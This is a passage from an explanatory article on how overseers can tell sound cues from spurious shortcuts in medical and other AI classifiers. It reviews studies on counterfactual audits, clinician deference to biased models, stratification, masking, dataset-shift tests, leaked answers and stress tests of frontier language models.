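| Established signs | Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic pictures |
| Established signs | Blue-white veil over the lesion | Affected some classifiers, SIIM-ISIC most |
| Debatable | Brown spots on nearby skin | Towards melanoma or benign, depending on the classifier |
| Debatable | Hair | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic pictures, sometimes towards melanoma in clinical ones |
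| Debatable | Skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm, seldom important for the others |
| Likely artefacts | Pink tint | Towards melanoma or benign, depending on the classifier |
| Likely artefacts | Darker picture or cooler colours | Affected SIIM-ISIC |

Darker pigment was the most common difference for every classifier, and dermatologists noted it in most pairs. But a classifier can treat an established sign of malignancy as evidence that a lesion is benign. ModelDerm, which had trained only on clinical photographs, missed a melanoma in a dermoscopic picture partly because the lesion was dark. A classifier can also interpret an established sign correctly and still be wrong. Scanoma raised a false alarm over a dark lesion with an irregular pigment pattern, and the dermatologists on the research team said they would have biopsied it too.

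Hair and skin grooves are debatable cues because they may show where on the body a lesion is, and grooves may also reflect the patient's age. Their link to the diagnosis could equally be an accident of the training data. Roxana Daneshjou, a co-author, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. In the dermoscopic pictures, however, hair usually pushed the classifiers towards "benign", so an accidental link there would require hair to have appeared more often with benign lesions in the training data.

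Cues from lighting and camera settings are the easiest to reject, but they can be hard to identify. In clinical photographs, darker skin around the lesion consistently moved the classifiers' predictions towards melanoma, and the effect was strongest for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. The classifiers may have responded to skin tone, dim light, or both, and the image pairs could not show which. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying. Camera makers have often tuned their products for light skin, so a classifier that is sensitive to lighting may treat dark-skinned patients differently even if it does not respond to skin tone.

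### Should a classifier use brown spots?

A dermatologist could defend or reject brown spots on the skin around a lesion as a cue for melanoma. The spots may be a sign of age or past sun exposure, and sun exposure is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guideline for diagnosing the disease lists them.

The audit offers one piece of evidence against at least some of the classifiers. The spots shifted some classifiers' predictions towards melanoma and others' towards "benign", and both shifts can hardly be right for the same patients.

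The argument from sun exposure also has a gap, because the classifiers had to separate melanomas from lesions that look like melanoma, and age or sunlight might make those lesions more common too. As an invented example, suppose a clinic sees 1,000 suspicious lesions, of which 100 are melanomas, and 40 of the melanomas have brown spots nearby. If 180 of the 900 harmless lesions also have spots nearby, a lesion with spots has a 40 in 220 chance of being melanoma, or 18%, compared with 10% for all lesions. But if 450 of the harmless lesions have spots nearby, the chance is 40 in 490, or 8%, and the spots are a weak sign that the lesion is harmless. In both cases the spots could come from the same real risk factor. A dermatologist can explain why spots might matter, but only counts from the clinic can show whether they make melanoma more or less likely.

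Even a cue that shifts a prediction in the right direction may not suit every use. Brown spots reflect the condition of a person's skin in general rather than of one lesion, so they can't help someone decide which of two neighbouring moles to show a doctor. A doctor who has already asked about sun exposure and then relies on a score that includes the spots may count that exposure twice.

### The classifier that agreed most with the dermatologists

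DeGrave and colleagues also measured how often each dermatologist and each classifier chose the same image in a pair as the more malignant one. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two images to choose from, chance agreement is about 50%. A dermatologist who agreed with a classifier on 80% of the pairs would have a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.6. Agreement on 40% would give −0.2, meaning the two usually chose different images.

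Scanoma had the highest agreement on both clinical and dermoscopic pictures, while ModelDerm's kappa was negative on the dermoscopic ones. Other classifiers were better than Scanoma at detecting melanoma. SIIM-ISIC was the best at this on clinical photographs, even though it had not been trained on any.

An overseer who chose the classifier whose reasoning most resembled a dermatologist's would therefore have chosen a less accurate one. The more accurate classifiers may have relied on useful cues that dermatologists overlook or on shortcuts that happened to work on these pictures, and kappa doesn't show which.

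Here too, higher accuracy was little reason to favor a classifier. None of the five performed satisfactorily on a third collection of 282 clinical pictures, which they could not have trained on.

### A panel with more than doctors on it

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and other Google researchers (2023) applied a related method, StylEx, to a wider range of medical images. Their eight prediction tasks used photographs of the outer eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. Doctors do some of these tasks themselves, such as spotting a cataract, but aren't trained to do others, such as telling from a retina whether someone smokes.

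The researchers trained a classifier for each task, then trained a generator to reproduce each image closely enough that the classifier gave it the same score. Next, software changed the generator's internal settings one at a time and picked those that most often moved the classifier's output by more than 0.15. Each of these settings corresponds to one visible attribute, such as the width of the blood vessels. DeGrave and colleagues' generators could change several things at once, and the dermatologists had to separate them.

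In the last stage, a panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a medical specialist in the type of image looked at images with each attribute made stronger or weaker. The specialist suggested what each attribute was, and the panel discussed why it might help the classifier.

Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a later account of the project, list the four categories that the panel used: known associations, associations in the clinical literature that could use more statistical checking, new associations that deserve research, and associations that probably come from confounding or other bias. Some examples:

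- *Known.* Spoke-like streaks in the lens raised the cataract score, and wider retinal veins raised the score for smoking.
- *Possibly new.* Paler eyelid edges raised the score for high blood sugar. The panel thought that this might reflect a disease of the eyelid glands that is more common in people with diabetes. It remains a hypothesis, although doctors have later confirmed some signs that models found first.
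- *Probably confounded.* Thicker eyeliner raised the score for low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Women wear more eye makeup than men and more often have low haemoglobin.

A doctor may know that eyeliner has no effect on the blood, but other confounders are harder to recognise. One attribute was a pale ring around the cornea that becomes more common with age. The researchers' measure of blood sugar also tends to rise with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the classifier's score for high blood sugar. The panel found a likely reason in the source of the photographs, a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that referred its sickest patients elsewhere. The older people who remained tended to be healthier. Like the asthma rule, the pattern probably reflected how a health service had handled its patients.

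Experts can often find a plausible explanation for either of two opposite results, so an overseer needs to check their explanations against the data. One classifier predicted patients' race from chest X-rays, partly by the height of the collarbones. Collarbones tend to look higher in X-rays taken at a hospital bedside, and Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates, so the panel would have expected high collarbones to raise the score for "Black", but they lowered it. The panel then suggested that this dataset might have an unusual share of white patients among its bedside X-rays. Lang and Cole-Lewis report that the researchers checked, and that the racial mix did differ between bedside and other X-rays in the direction that would explain the result.

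Some of the panel's material was also weak. The researchers wanted classifiers with an AUROC of about 0.8 or more, so that there would be something worth explaining, but four of the eight fell short. The classifier that produced the possible new sign in the eyelids, which was for high blood sugar, had the lowest AUROC, at 0.70. In some cases, the experts could see that an image had changed but could not describe or make sense of the change.

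### Diagnosing with help from a biased model

Most doctors who use AI will never take part in an audit. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians notice a bad cue while making diagnoses. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

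Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six AI ratings came from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biased models rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

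Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the changes from there:

| AI help | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |

Although the heatmaps showed the bias clearly, they did not help the clinicians recover from the biased model's effect. For a patient without pneumonia, one heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, because bone density is a clue to age, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

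A clinician could benefit from that heatmap only by noticing that the coloured areas were in the wrong place, concluding that the rating was worthless, and then reaching a diagnosis without it. The study measured only the diagnoses. Some clinicians may have noticed the odd heatmap and still let the rating influence them.

Heatmaps don't seem to add much to good models either. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the second gain could be due to chance. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 118 people understood and trusted counterfactual images more than two other kinds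 of explanation. But they were not medical experts, and people can trust an explanation without judging it correctly.

### When the explanation is persuasive

Written explanations can do more harm than heatmaps. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or an explanation from a language model. These are the changes in their accuracy, in percentage points:

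| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model's text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The text explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not the AI was right. A separate model, GPT-4V, wrote them, giving reasons for whatever answer the classifier had reached. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's symmetry, colour and border. A reader who checked only whether dermatologists use these signs would have accepted the explanation, because they do. But the signs were ambiguous in that photograph, and the classifier may have used something else.

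Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a skin condition from a photograph. Working alone, the physicians ranked the right condition first in 11.5% of cases, and AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI answers hardly changed their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their medical expertise.

The evidence for this claim is weaker than it looks, though the claim may be true. Doctors who are right about one photograph in nine have little accuracy to lose, so a wrong suggestion could change their answers a great deal without changing their scores. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more convincing, because the researchers classed a larger share of the students as deferential. However, they counted anyone as deferential who was right only when the AI was right, including a doctor who rejected the AI's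 wrong answer but gave a different wrong one.

### When the results contradict the AI

A doctor who can't judge a cue from an explanation might still find out from experience that the AI is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered.

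In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The drug's true effect was therefore 70 − 20, or 50 points. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the true effect was zero. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
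|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

The physicians' own treatment choices helped to make the labels seem right. At these treatment rates, a typical physician in the first experiment would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only about 14 of the others, because the physician had given more of the first group an effective drug. The physician would also have left only about three of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happened without the drug. The typhoid doctor with unwashed hands also produced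 the evidence for his hunches through his own actions.

These experiments did not include explanations, so they did not directly test how doctors judge cues. They were also artificial, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and were not told whether the AI was experimental or had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable under these conditions, but argue that the recoveries should at least have changed the physicians' ratings of the drug.

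### Why auditors may do better

The auditors, DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists, had an easier job in several ways. They compared two versions of the same lesion, so they only had to notice what differed. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw one X-ray with coloured areas and had to work out which property of those areas mattered.

Blinding probably helped too, because the dermatologists could not defer to the classifier without knowing which image it had scored as malignant. In Xu and colleagues' study, participants were more likely to be deferential if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own opinion. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among physicians who also read a language model's explanation. Auditors also know that the model might be at fault. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) tested 175 students who classified tissue samples and found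 that a warning about the AI's errors made them less likely to adopt its bias.

Seeing many cases also helped. A pinker background in one pair means little, but it is hard to dismiss in 42% of pairs, as was found for the SIIM-ISIC classifier. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw only three ratings from biased models. Seeing many cases is not enough by itself, though, because Vinas and colleagues' physicians saw 60 patients and did not learn that the labels were wrong. They saw each patient either with the drug or without it, whereas a counterfactual pair shows two versions of the same case.

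Auditors also have no patient to treat, so they can spend a minute and a half on a pair of images and think only about the model. A clinician has to weigh the symptoms, the X-ray and the AI's rating to make a diagnosis.

All this is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. They used different doctors, diseases, explanations and measures, so they can't show how much any one feature of the audits contributed.

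More importantly, no one checked the judgments about which cues were sound. The dermatologists recorded which features differed, and DeGrave and colleagues decided which of these were legitimate by comparing them with the medical literature and the opinions of two dermatologists. The colour shift confirmed that the classifiers responded to a pink tint, but no experiment tested whether brown spots or hair were sound cues. A different pair of dermatologists might have sorted the features differently. DeGrave and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can miss patterns that people don't notice or can't describe, and features that seldom appear in the pictures, such as the coloured patches in some skin-lesion datasets.

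Researchers could test auditors much as Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations, by training models on cues already known to be sound or spurious. They could then give some doctors counterfactual pairs and others heatmaps, hide the model's answer from half of each group, and count how many sound cues the doctors reject and how many spurious ones they accept. They could also test whether an audit helps the doctors who use the model afterwards. A dermatologist warned that a classifier responds to pink light might check the lighting before trusting the score, or might soon forget the warning.

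## Which tests on data separate a sound cue from a fragile one?

Besides asking experts about a model's cue, an overseer can test whether the cue is likely to keep working when conditions change. Most such tests compare the model's results on two sets of cases chosen to differ in one respect. The sets usually differ in other respects too, so both good and bad results are easy to misread.

### Holding a confounder fixed

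Pathologists grade tumours by how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope. Some mutations are more common in high-grade tumours, so a model meant to detect a mutation from a tissue image could do fairly well by judging the grade instead. To check for this, an overseer can *stratify* the test cases, which means sorting them by grade and measuring the model's AUROC within each group.

Suppose 60 of 100 high-grade tumours have a mutation, and 10 of 100 low-grade ones do. A model that detects only the grade predicts the mutation with an AUROC of 0.77 across all 200 tumours. It gives every tumour of the same grade the same score, so its AUROC within each grade is 0.50.

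*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, 2026) applied this test to models that predict biomarkers, measurable features of a tumour, such as mutations, that help doctors choose a treatment. The study covered more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Two of the models predicted mutations in the gene TP53 in endometrial tumours. One had an AUROC of 0.83 for all tumours and 0.77 for high-grade tumours alone. The other fell from 0.86 to 0.77. Both still did far better than guessing within the high-grade group, so they had learned more than the tumour's grade.

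An even simpler check is to see how well the confounder predicts the target without AI. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, the AI systems scored just over 80% on some biomarkers, while the tumour grade alone scored around 75%. Pathologists already record the grade, so for those biomarkers the AI added about five percentage points to what hospitals could predict from existing records.

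Stratifying also shows whether a model can separate two biomarkers that often occur together. Many colorectal cancers with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, also have a BRAF mutation, but the two call for different drugs. Dawood found that models that predict either one did substantially worse when the other was held fixed. A model that confuses them can have a high overall AUROC and still lead doctors to the wrong treatment.

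A lower score within a group does not prove that the model relied on the confounder. High-grade tumours resemble one another more than tumours of mixed grades do, so even a model that recognised the mutation directly might rank them less accurately. If the mutation makes tissue look more abnormal, holding the grade fixed also removes some real evidence of the mutation.

A steady score can also mislead, because grade is a coarse label. Two high-grade tumours can look abnormal to different degrees, which leaves a model some room to use the same shortcut within the group. Stratifying also works only for confounders that were recorded, and it can leave few cases in each group. In the invented example, the AUROC for low-grade tumours would depend on only ten tumours with the mutation.

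### Cases where the cue points the wrong way

In a *conflict case*, the suspected cue points to the wrong answer. For example, if the suspected cue for a collapsed lung is a chest drain, an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a drain is a conflict case. If a model relies on the cue, its mistakes should be concentrated in these cases.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search for such cases in text. The researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019, on deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. A newer language model generated 625 patterns that might give away the answer, each written as a line of code that could check every example. Ten were left after the researchers removed duplicates, faulty code and patterns with weak links to the answers.

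One of the ten was a negation word, such as "not" or "never", in the second sentence, which often goes with "contradiction". A screening test looks only at pairs with a different correct answer. These counts are invented:

| Pairs that are not contradictions | Number | Model answers "contradiction" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a negation word | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Without one | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |

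The gap of ten percentage points is about seven times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But sentences with "not" may be harder to understand for other reasons, and the model might make the same mistakes if someone rephrased them without the word.

Ravuru and Srivastava therefore added a counterfactual check. One language model rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and a second one checked the meaning. They counted a pattern as used if removing it significantly lowered the probability that the tested model gave to the answer linked to it. All ten patterns had passed the screening for both BERT and RoBERTa, but the check confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

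The pattern most strongly linked to an answer was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It made the odds of a contradiction ten times higher, but the check did not confirm it for either model. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong link in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is a doubtful example. Removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 percentage points on average, almost as much as removing negation words (7.9), which the check confirmed for both models. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the check may have had too few examples to detect its effect.

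The check gave a different result for film reviews. Words such as "superb" and "stupid" predict whether a review is positive, but removing them changed BERT's output by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 word lists tested counted as used by the model. The edits had to preserve the reviewer's opinion, so other words presumably expressed it. BERT seems to have responded to meaning rather than to particular words, which is how one would want a model to treat a sound cue. The researchers trained only one model for this part.

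They also ran the check on models that flag toxic comments. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, and removing mentions of sexual orientation lowered it by 49. Both figures may be too high, because the edits often removed several patterns at once. Relying on mentions of sexual orientation is a serious fault, because people often mention it without abusing anyone, but an insult is a reasonable sign of a toxic comment. Both patterns were on the list of spurious features, and the check counted both as used, so it did not separate the fault from the reasonable sign.

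The edits are a weak point as well. When the researchers audited 100 of them, six had changed the right answer. The method also misses shortcuts that can't be written as a line of code, such as a writer's style or the topic of a text.

### Data from a new source

A model that relies on the practices of one hospital should do worse at another. In 2021, DeGrave and two colleagues found that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays did much worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied any training data.

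When data comes from many sources, researchers can leave each source out of training in turn and test on it. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 datasets of harmless and malicious chatbot prompts. A classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 when every dataset supplied both training and test examples, but 0.912 when it was tested on datasets left out of training. Some datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so features that identified the dataset also helped predict the label. A second classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

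Fomin also measured which features were responsible. The classifier gives each feature a weight, and *coefficient retention* measures how much of that weight survives when a dataset is missing:

retention = the lowest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets)

For example, a feature has a weight of 0.80 when the classifier learns from datasets A, B and C. Its weight is 0.76 without A, 0.72 without B and 0.08 without C. The ratios are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, so its retention is 0.10, and nearly all of its weight depends on dataset C. A ratio is negative when the feature counts as evidence of malice with all the datasets but as evidence of harmlessness without one of them.

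By this measure, between 28% and 44% of the most important features were dataset shortcuts, depending on the model. Multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention can also improve explanations. If the feature above contributed 1.6 points to a decision, its adjusted contribution would be 0.16. When Fomin adjusted explanations this way, the ranking of the top 20 features changed for about 98% of prompts.

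But a feature can have low retention for a good reason. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, the feature that detects it will lose its weight when that dataset is missing.

High retention does not prove that a cue is sound, because a new source may share the old confounder. Hospitals everywhere use chest drains, so a model that relied on them could do well at many new hospitals, and the drain would keep its weight whichever hospital the researchers left out. X-rays taken before treatment at the original hospital would test for this confounder better than data from any number of new hospitals.

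Sometimes the confounder is present in both datasets but relates differently to the target. In Dawood's study, another model for TP53 mutations had an AUROC of 0.70 among high-grade tumours in one collection and 0.36 among those in a second. At 0.36, the model usually ranks a tumour without the mutation above one with it. Dawood explains the difference by saying that the mutation was more common in high-grade tumours in the first collection and less common in them in the second. Since both figures are for high-grade tumours only, this explanation holds only if the model was responding to finer differences in appearance than the grade records. Dawood adds that a score can also rise at a new site if the confounder predicts the target better there.

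A sound cue can fail at a new hospital for ordinary reasons. The lung edge may be harder to see if the hospital X-rays more patients lying down or uses older equipment. Its patients may have smaller lung collapses, or its radiologists may label doubtful cases differently. As a check, doctors could read the same X-rays without the model. If they also do worse than usual, the problem may be the X-rays or the labels.

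### Hiding the part that matters

An overseer who doesn't suspect a particular confounder can hide the part of the image that should matter. If the model still does well, it must be using something else.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tried this with 93,203 chest X-rays and five conditions, including pneumonia and collapsed lung. For all five conditions, models trained on whole X-rays did better on test images without the lungs than on images that showed only the lungs. As the researchers enlarged the mask, the AUROC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the mask covered the whole image.

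They also trained models on X-rays with a box covering the lungs. For pneumonia, these models had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. The edges of the X-rays therefore seem to contain more information about pneumonia than those three facts do.

However, some of what lies outside the lungs is relevant. One of the conditions was an enlarged heart, which remains visible if the mask follows the outline of the lungs. Another was fluid around the lungs, some of which may lie outside the mask. The box is the fairer test for the heart because it hides the heart too. It also hides the outline of the lungs, which could itself be a clue.

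It also matters whether the lungs were hidden during training or only during testing. A model trained without the lungs shows that the rest of the image contains useful information, but finding out whether an existing model uses that information requires testing that model.

The results for glaucoma, an eye disease, were more reassuring at first. Doctors diagnose it from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and especially from the size of the hollow in the disc compared with the disc itself. Sourget and colleagues trained and tested a separate set of models on each version of 1,345 photographs:

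| Visible part of the photograph | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a box around the disc | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the models did little or no better than chance, as expected if signs of glaucoma appear only in the disc. But they were not very good even with the whole photograph, so removing the disc could not have lowered their performance much.

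The researchers then enlarged the visible area in the pictures of only one group, either healthy eyes or eyes with glaucoma. Even a slight enlargement let the models trained on discs alone separate the groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. These models were evidently sensitive to the size of the visible area, although disc size by itself is not a sign of glaucoma. Hiding the disc could not have revealed this shortcut, because it was a property of the disc. Models trained on whole photographs might be less sensitive to it, since they never saw a cut-out disc.

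### Removing words that reveal the answer

Some data contain traces of the answer because someone wrote them after learning it. For example, a model that predicts court outcomes from the judge's account of the facts in a judgment may pick up phrases the judge chose to justify the decision. Those phrases don't exist when a claimant is deciding whether to sue.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal. The models read short summaries of the judgments and predicted whether each claim won, lost or ended some other way. The summaries were supposed to leave out the result, but human reviewers found hints of it in about a quarter of the test claims.

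Watson and colleagues' most successful readable model used 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model flagged 200 of them as possible leaks, including "claimant failed to". The researchers then measured the effect of these 200 phrases in three ways. The scores are macro-F1, out of 100. This measure rewards a model for finding the claims with each outcome while avoiding false alarms, and it counts the three outcomes equally.

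| Version of the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with all phrases | 62.27 |
| Trained with all phrases, tested without the flagged ones | 60.85 |
| Trained and tested without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |
| Trained and tested with only the flagged phrases | 56.07 |

The score in the bottom row greatly overstates how much the full model depended on the phrases flagged as leaks. With only those phrases, 4% of the total, the model did nearly as well as with all of them, and better than legal experts who read the same summaries and scored about 51. But removing the flagged phrases lowered the original model's score by less than a point and a half, and a model that never saw them did almost as well as the original. Either the flagged phrases or the remaining ones were enough for most of the predictions.

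Watson and colleagues conclude that models can still find useful information after the leaks are gone. This conclusion is only as reliable as the list of leaks, which is doubtful. A law professor and a doctoral student each checked 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73%. The language model agreed with the student on 67% and with the professor on 53%, which is close to what tossing a coin would give. The retrained model may therefore have used leaks that nobody flagged. Even a summary with no suspicious phrases may include only the facts that the judge found important in hindsight.

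The list may also contain sound cues. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common type of claim about unpaid wages. A claimant would know the type of claim from the start, and some types may well succeed more often than others.

Documents written before the decision would avoid the problem, but researchers can rarely get them. An earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights used such documents, and its models performed worse. Watson and colleagues point out that the drop has two possible causes, because early documents may lack both the leaks and facts that the court later relied on.

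### Stress tests of frontier models

Outsiders usually can't see the training data of the largest language models or retrain them, but they can alter the questions. Gu (2025) describes such tests on medical questions with images, in which researchers removed the images, swapped them for others, or shuffled the answer options. Removing an image is a form of masking, and swapping it can create a conflict case in which the text suggests one answer and the new image another. Shuffling the options should not change which one the model chooses.

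The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, all from 2024 and 2025. Leading models could often guess the right answer with key information missing, but slight changes to a question could confuse them. Some of their written reasoning was convincing but wrong. Nature Medicine published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, with a slightly different list of models.

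A correct answer without the image doesn't always show a flaw in the model, since the text may describe the patient so fully that a doctor wouldn't need the image either. Gu also had clinicians help assess the benchmarks and found that they vary widely in what they measure.

Results for somewhat newer models are mixed. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models the January 2026 exams that Spain uses to select trainees in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best score was 94.8%. On questions that came with an image, the odds of a right answer were 0.33 times the odds on other questions when the models received the image, and 0.11 times when they did not. For a model that gets 95% of the other questions right, this would mean about 86% with the image and 68% without it. So the images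 seem to have helped, although the models could probably have answered many of these questions without them.

The study also checked for a simpler shortcut, using a program that saw only surface features such as the length of the options. The program got 34.4% of the questions right, about the same as always picking the longest option, and the models were not clearly more accurate on the questions it got right. These surface features therefore can't explain scores above 90%, though subtler ones might contribute.

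Another test is to compare mistakes, since the chick sexers' mistakes matched those of novices who had learned the same cue. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón checked whether the models struggled with the questions that human candidates found hard. The correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.63 in a simulation where models had the same difficulties as people but were uniformly better. The models probably answered partly by different means, which could be shortcuts or just a much better memory for facts.

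The 2026 study *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* tested 16 models on standard medical exam questions, then altered only the questions each model had answered correctly, to see whether it would still get them right.

This is a sensible way to look for fragile successes, but some answers will change even without fragility. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 20, each with four options. It will get about 85 right. If it is then tested on altered versions of those 85 and guesses afresh on the ones it doesn't know, it will get about 81 right, a fall of more than 4% that the alterations did not cause. Repeating the original questions would measure this effect.

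The newest models in these medical tests came out in late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The figures may not apply to the stronger models, but the same tests can be run on them.

### Choosing between the tests

Most of these tests work only if someone suspects a particular cue, or at least knows which part of the input should matter. That is difficult when people can't see the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* proposes a test for whether a model uses traces of an attribute such as a patient's sex in a brain scan. Researchers train a balanced model on data in which sex and disease are unrelated, and another model to predict sex. They then rank the regions of the image by their importance to each of these models and to the suspect model. If the suspect model's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced model's is, the suspect model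 may be using the same traces as the sex predictor. The method relies on heatmaps, so it shares their faults, and it requires a record of each patient's sex.

No single test is enough, but some make up for the weaknesses of others. Testing on data from a new hospital can expose a confounder that nobody recorded, and stratifying can expose one that all the hospitals share. The quicker tests are worth running first. Stratifying needs only records that a hospital may already have, whereas data from a new hospital can take months to arrange.

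| Test | Data needed | What a good result can miss | What else can cause a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratify by the confounder | A record of the confounder for each case, and enough cases in each group | Confounders that nobody recorded, and differences within a group | Cases within a group are harder to tell apart |
| Conflict cases | Cases where the cue and the right answer disagree | Cues that nobody suspected | These cases are harder for other reasons |
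| Counterfactual edits | Edits that remove the cue but keep the right answer | Cues that are too rare, or too vague to edit | The edit changed something else, or the cue is sound |
| New source | Labelled cases from elsewhere | Confounders that both places share | Different equipment, patients or labels |
| Coefficient retention | Several datasets, and a model with readable weights | Confounders that all the datasets share | A real feature occurs in only one dataset |
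| Hide the relevant region | An outline of the region in each image | Shortcuts inside the region | Useful signs lie outside the region |
| Remove leaked answers | A list of leaks, and ideally the chance to retrain | Leaks that are not on the list | The list includes sound cues |
| Stress tests | Exam questions and access to the model | Cues that the alterations leave in place | The text was enough to answer the question, or the first answer was a lucky guess |
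| Compare important regions | A record of the suspected trait, and two extra models | Traits that nobody recorded | Both models need the same region for different reasons |

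## What can be done when no test case separates the two cues?

Suppose every X-ray of a collapsed lung that a hospital can find also shows a chest drain, and none of its other X-rays do. A model that uses the lung edge and a model that uses the drain will then give the same answers on all of these X-rays, so the hospital can't tell them apart by their accuracy.

Training can't separate the two cues either. Take an invented model that answers "collapsed lung" at 4 points or more:

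score = a × edge + b × drain

Here "edge" and "drain" are 1 if the cue is visible and 0 if not. In the hospital's data they are always equal, so only the sum of a and b affects the score:

| a | b | Score with both cues | Score with neither | Score for an untreated patient (edge only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

All three versions fit the data perfectly, but only the first finds the untreated patient.

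In 2024, the AI safety researcher Samuel Marks called such models *behaviorally identical classifiers*. Two classifiers are behaviorally identical on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. Here, one reaches its answers in the intended way, the other does not, and the overseer has to work out which is which.

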